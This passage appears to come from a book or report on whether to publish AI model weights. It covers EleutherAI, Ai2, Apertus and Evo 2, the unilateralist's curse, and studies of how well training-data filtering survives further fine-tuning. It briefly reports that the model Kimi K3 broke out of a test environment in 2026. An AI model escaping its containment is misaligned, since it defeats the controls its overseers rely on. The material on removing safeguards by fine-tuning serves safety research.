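There is a good case that defenders gain more from DARPA's systems than attackers do. The systems work from source code, so a company that keeps its code private can search it for flaws while outsiders cannot. Both sides can search open-source programs, but the maintainers can do so before they release a new version. Finding flaws first helps only if users install the repairs, and attackers will also benefit when better AI models appear, because they can connect them to the same published systems.

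The NSA has also kept secrets that left civilians exposed. It reportedly knew of a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for more than five years and, instead of telling Microsoft, used it to break into computers with a program called EternalBlue. Telling Microsoft would have helped protect American companies and hospitals, which also used Windows, but the NSA preferred to keep its advantage. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and in May criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

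The distinction therefore describes the easy cases. When knowledge of a software flaw could be used either to protect civilians or to mount an attack, several US agencies weigh the two uses through a formal procedure, and they keep some flaws secret. The theft of EternalBlue also lends some support to Zuckerberg's argument, because an intelligence agency with far better security than most companies could not protect a small program.

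Defence bodies sometimes publish a tool because it is useful to them only if civilians have it too. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, and released its code under a free licence in 2004. If only American officials had used Tor, anyone who saw a Tor connection would have known that it belonged to an American official. The navy needed other people to use it too, even though they would include criminals and foreign spies.

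A general-purpose model is harder to categorise than any of these tools, because the same weights can be used to repair a program, attack it, summarise intelligence or plan a supply route. A defence body could not publish such a model and limit it to protective uses. It also doesn't need to publish one, since companies already do. DARPA and the NSA released specialised software and left decisions about the underlying models to their developers.

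Armies can then keep secret only what they add to the public model. If a defence ministry fine-tunes Llama on classified reports, as Kaplan suggests, it can keep the resulting model private even though the base model is public. Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for military work, only to users in controlled US government systems. Meta could not keep the original weights from the PLA, but the Pentagon can withhold its military data and the models trained on them, provided it prevents a leak like the NSA's in 2017.

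## University and non-profit groups: EleutherAI, Ai2, Apertus and Evo 2

A university that publishes a model gives up almost no income, because it wouldn't have sold access anyway. In the invented example of when to release, a developer that makes no profit from selling access publishes at once, and academic groups usually do. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes the open sharing of models and code as "routine and expected". Researchers also build their reputations on work that others use and cite, and few people will cite a model they can't get hold of.

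Scientists also need to be able to repeat each other's experiments. The control that lets a company withdraw a dangerous model also lets it change or withdraw one used in published research, which can make the results impossible to check. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its model for writing programs, three days' notice that it would shut the model down. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University counted about 100 academic papers that had used it. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers, but it did not have to.

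Academic groups rarely have a good option between publishing a model and keeping it to themselves. A paid interface would require servers that run day and night and staff to vet customers. Many groups would have to leave their model unused if they did not publish it.

Academics are still not neutral judges of risk. Researchers get credit for publishing a model, especially if they publish first, and hardly any for withholding one. Universities, like companies, also bear little of the harm that other people do with their models.

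The four groups in the table all published their weights, training data and training code.

| Group | Model | Largest version | Main funders of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX (2022) | 20 billion weights | Donors of computing time |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion weights | Paul Allen's estate and foundation, the US government, Nvidia |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL | Apertus (2025) | 70 billion weights | Swiss public funds |
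| Arc Institute | Evo 2 (2025) | 40 billion weights | Private donors, with Nvidia as a partner |

### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had withheld. EleutherAI names Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. Over the next two years the volunteers published three models that each became the largest open-source language model in the world, according to a statement to the US Senate by Biderman, one of the group's leaders. She said the founders thought OpenAI's decision had held back research on what such models can do and how they are biased.

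The group set out its reasons in 2021, in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some safety research, such as working out what happens inside a model, requires the weights of a large one.
2. GPT-3 already exists and has not caused a catastrophe, so models of its size are not dangerous on that scale.
3. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model is to build. Several well-funded developers have since built their own.
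4. A few very dangerous actors will cause nearly all the harm, and nobody can keep the technology from them.
5. Publication therefore mainly helps people who could not build a model themselves, especially researchers.

The first step of EleutherAI's argument has held up well. The fourth is doubtful because it assumes that the most dangerous people can afford to train a model themselves. A state propaganda office may be able to, but a small-time fraudster can't, and a free model helps him as much as it helps a graduate student. EleutherAI can't argue both that access was so scarce that its release transformed research and that the release gave nothing to people with bad intentions and little money.

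The third step is the inference that others who could build such a model would also publish it. Companies in China and South Korea announced models larger than GPT-3 within about a year of the paper, but outsiders could not get the weights of a model that size until two years after it, when Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers in May 2022. BLOOM became available to everyone that July. EleutherAI's own largest model was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3. Members of EleutherAI also contributed to BLOOM, so the others expected to release such a model anyway included some of EleutherAI's own members.

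EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay private. It wrote that it would not release one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3. Kimi K3, which broke out of a test environment in 2026, has less than a three-hundredth of a quadrillion weights, so a quadrillion-weight limit alone would have allowed its release.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

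Leahy had earlier withheld a model himself. In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, he trained his own version and planned to publish it. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from AI, helped to persuade him that this would set a bad precedent. Two students at Brown University published their own copy that August, so Leahy's decision delayed a public copy by a few months at most. He later told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that the falling cost of convincing fake content was part of an inevitable trend, whether or not EleutherAI released a model.

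*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, gives grounds to distrust such reasoning. When several well-meaning groups can each take a step alone, and each judges for itself whether the step would do good, some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. The step happens as soon as one group acts, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and harmful steps happen more often than they would if the groups judged together.

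Suppose ten groups could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes the model is 65%.

The table shows how this changes if a release needs the support of more than one group, assuming that each group also recognises a beneficial release 90% of the time.

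| Groups that must favour release | Chance that a harmful model comes out | Chance that a beneficial model comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All 10 | Almost 0% | 35% |

A single second opinion prevents more than half of the harmful releases and has almost no downside. If every group has a veto, however, one mistaken pessimist can block a useful model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each group give weight to what the others think, by talking to them, following the majority, or asking why nobody else has acted. In AI the gain would probably be smaller than in the table, because researchers read the same papers and have similar incentives. If all ten groups always reach the same verdict, a second opinion adds nothing, though the chance of a harmful release is then only 10%.

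Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish model weights, so one developer can publish a model that another has judged too dangerous to release.

With the same numbers, the claim that someone else will release the model anyway is probably true: for any one of the ten groups, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is 61%. But a group that publishes raises that chance to 100%, so it is still responsible for a large part of the expected harm. If all ten groups publish because each expects another to do so, they make their prediction come true, and the chance of release rises from 65% to 100%.

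The argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway holds when an equally useful model is already public, as the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 was when OpenAI released the full version. It is weaker when others could build such a model but haven't decided to publish it, since they may be waiting to see what everyone else does. A fair test is whether the group can name the other developer, the model and the likely date. A group that can say only that somebody will eventually release one is using the argument as an excuse.

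Timing matters even if another release is certain. If a group publishes six months before its rival, criminals get such a model six months earlier and defenders have six months less to prepare.

Publishing a model can also increase the number of groups able to build the next one. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a 90% range of one to six months. The estimate for Meta's OPT-175B is only two weeks, because Meta had more staff and experience. These are one analyst's judgments, but it makes sense that shared code helps inexperienced groups most. If sharing raised the number of capable groups in the example from ten to twenty, the chance of a harmful release would rise from 65% to 88%.

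The argument is sound for most academic language models, because their developers have far less money than Moonshot or Meta, and anyone looking for a dangerous model can download a stronger one.

### Ai2: everything published, on other people's money

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, in 2014. Its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, describes the release of the "entire model flow" behind its main language models, including a way to trace a model back to its training data. A researcher who finds an odd claim in Olmo's output can search the training text for its source, whereas with Llama or Kimi they can only guess.

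Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five small models with 1,707 checkpoints in total, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). Scientists can examine successive checkpoints to find out when a model learned to do arithmetic or picked up a prejudice. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Ai2 estimates that it needs about a fifth as much memory as a conventional model of its size when reading long texts, which suits people with little hardware. Some other small models perform better at mathematics, coding or long texts.

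Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's later training stages until he left in 2026, admits in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were far from the frontier, even compared with others of the same size. He thinks they mattered as research infrastructure. Because Ai2 publishes every step, an outsider can change one, train the model again and see the effect. Lambert was pleased to find many graduate students at a leading university building on Olmo. But he thinks fully open methods for the later stages of training are about as far behind the companies' methods as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

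Money is the main reason Ai2 releases its models. The US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project in which Ai2 builds what NSF calls a "fully open suite" of models for American scientists. That comes to about $30 million a year, while training a single leading model costs hundreds of millions. Openness is also part of what the funders are paying for. Nvidia's contribution fits its usual interest in free models that need its chips.

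The funders also want to benefit the United States. One, quoted by Ai2, said the investments were about "securing U.S. global leadership in science and technology". But a Chinese university can download the resulting models as easily as an American one, so any American advantage will have to come from the people Ai2 trains and from its methods becoming the standard.

In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced that he was leaving. The chair of its board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that a non-profit can hardly afford such work. The board was considering whether trying to keep up with companies was the best use of donors' money. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Ai2's main funder was replacing its overall annual grant with money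 for individual proposals. The funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, is a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. The same people expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund said its broader strategies were still under development, and all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already funded.

GeekWire found that by May at least ten people had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 selects for people who believe in openness. In its job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, it asks applicants to be committed to releasing code, data and weights. Openness may well have helped Ai2 hire its Olmo researchers, but it did not keep them once Microsoft offered far more computing power. Microsoft is free to use what they learned from training models in public to build closed ones.

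Peter Clark, a founding member who took over as interim chief executive, said on Ai2's website that much of the institute's work "doesn't fit neatly into existing incentives", and that open models remained fundamental to it. Funding since then seems to be more for the kind of practical projects Hilf described. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). Ai2 plans to publish the training code. It has not given up on language models, since it released Olmicro in November as part of its week of fully open releases, but that release is little evidence of whether Ai2 can still afford large ones.

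A non-profit's openness depends on its funders, much as a company's depends on what else it sells. Funders can stop paying for new models, but they cannot recall models that have already been released.

### Apertus: a national model that anyone can have

Switzerland paid for Apertus, a language model, partly to avoid relying on foreign ones. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published it on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to support.

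Apertus gives Swiss institutions more independence than a downloaded foreign model does. A Swiss hospital that downloads Alibaba's Qwen can keep running it whatever the Chinese government does, but the hospital doesn't know what the model was trained on and could not make another. With Apertus, Swiss institutions have the data, the code and the people who did the work, so they can build a successor. They still depend on the United States for hardware, because the supercomputer that trained Apertus uses Nvidia's chips.

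A country could get this independence without publishing the model, by giving the weights only to its own hospitals, companies and ministries. The universities had other reasons to publish. Taxpayers had paid for the work, other scientists could check it, and outside users might improve it. Foreign armies and criminals gained almost nothing from the release, because Apertus was then only about as good as Meta's models of the year before. The same weakness limits its value as a national alternative, because a Swiss company that wants the best results will still use a foreign model.

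Developers who publish their training data face complaints that more secretive developers avoid. EleutherAI's first large dataset included a collection of nearly 200,000 books, most of them under copyright, and authors later sued several companies that had used it. The Apertus team left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even when the pages were collected before the owners objected.

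The Apertus team also had to plan for requests to delete personal data from a model it could not recall. It promised a filter that removes such data from the model's answers, and advised users to download the latest version every six months. Users who run Apertus on their own machines can ignore this advice.

### Evo 2: leaving out what might be dangerous

Evo 2 was the largest published model of its kind, so the argument that a stronger model is already available doesn't apply to it. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with Nvidia and researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. Evo 2 learned from DNA instead of ordinary text. Its training data contained 9.3 trillion chemical letters from the genomes of organisms ranging from bacteria to humans. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely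 to cause disease, and it can write new stretches of DNA. In a test on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it distinguished harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones more than 90% of the time.

A genome model such as Evo 2 might also help someone working on a dangerous virus. Before training, its developers removed from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. They then checked that Evo 2 performed poorly on such viruses, and published the weights, data and code.

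In data filtering, the developer leaves dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Once the weights are published, this safeguard is harder to undo than a trained refusal, but honest users lose the knowledge too. Evo 2 was filtered this way, so it is a poor choice for a laboratory working on a vaccine against a human virus.

Filtering training data can replace only part of what a kill switch does. A kill switch lets a developer respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, whereas a filter covers only those the developer thought of before training. Once the model is public, the developer also cannot undo a mistake in the filter.

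### How well does filtering last?

The most thorough public test on language models comes from a team at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. One learned from all the data, and the others from data without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They filtered the text in two stages:

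1. A program searched each document for words from a list of warning terms. About 92% of documents had fewer than two such terms and stayed in.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those that looked dangerous.

The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which made up 8.4% of the main training data. This also removed a lot of harmless biology.

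O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. In the harder form of the test, where the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. Previous safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned something dangerous, usually fail within a few hundred steps. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, one of these added safeguards quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not gain any of the missing knowledge. This matters for published models because thousands of people fine-tune them without intending to remove a safeguard.

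The study has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could read the information without the model, so the model might add little. Combining filtering with another safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood further training and supplied documents together. The 300 million tokens were also less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, so the study does not show how the models would fare against a well-funded and patient opponent. The models were small, and the test measured knowledge of facts. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the harmless ones it had learned.

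Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Researchers who tested Evo 2 after its release found that further training could restore some of what its developers had left out. In a 2026 review, Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole area of science than when it removes a narrow topic or tries to stop a general habit such as rudeness. Comparisons are hard because developers seldom reveal how much they filtered. Fully open groups can make them easier, since outsiders can inspect their data and repeat the training with a different filter, but someone with enough computing power could also repeat it with no filter.

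On the present evidence, filtering makes misuse slower and more expensive. It is worth doing when it takes less than 1% of the computing, but it does not justify publishing an otherwise unacceptable model. There is also no obvious way to apply it to hacking, the danger that worried Washington most in 2026. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, because a model that learns to repair software flaws also learns to recognise them.
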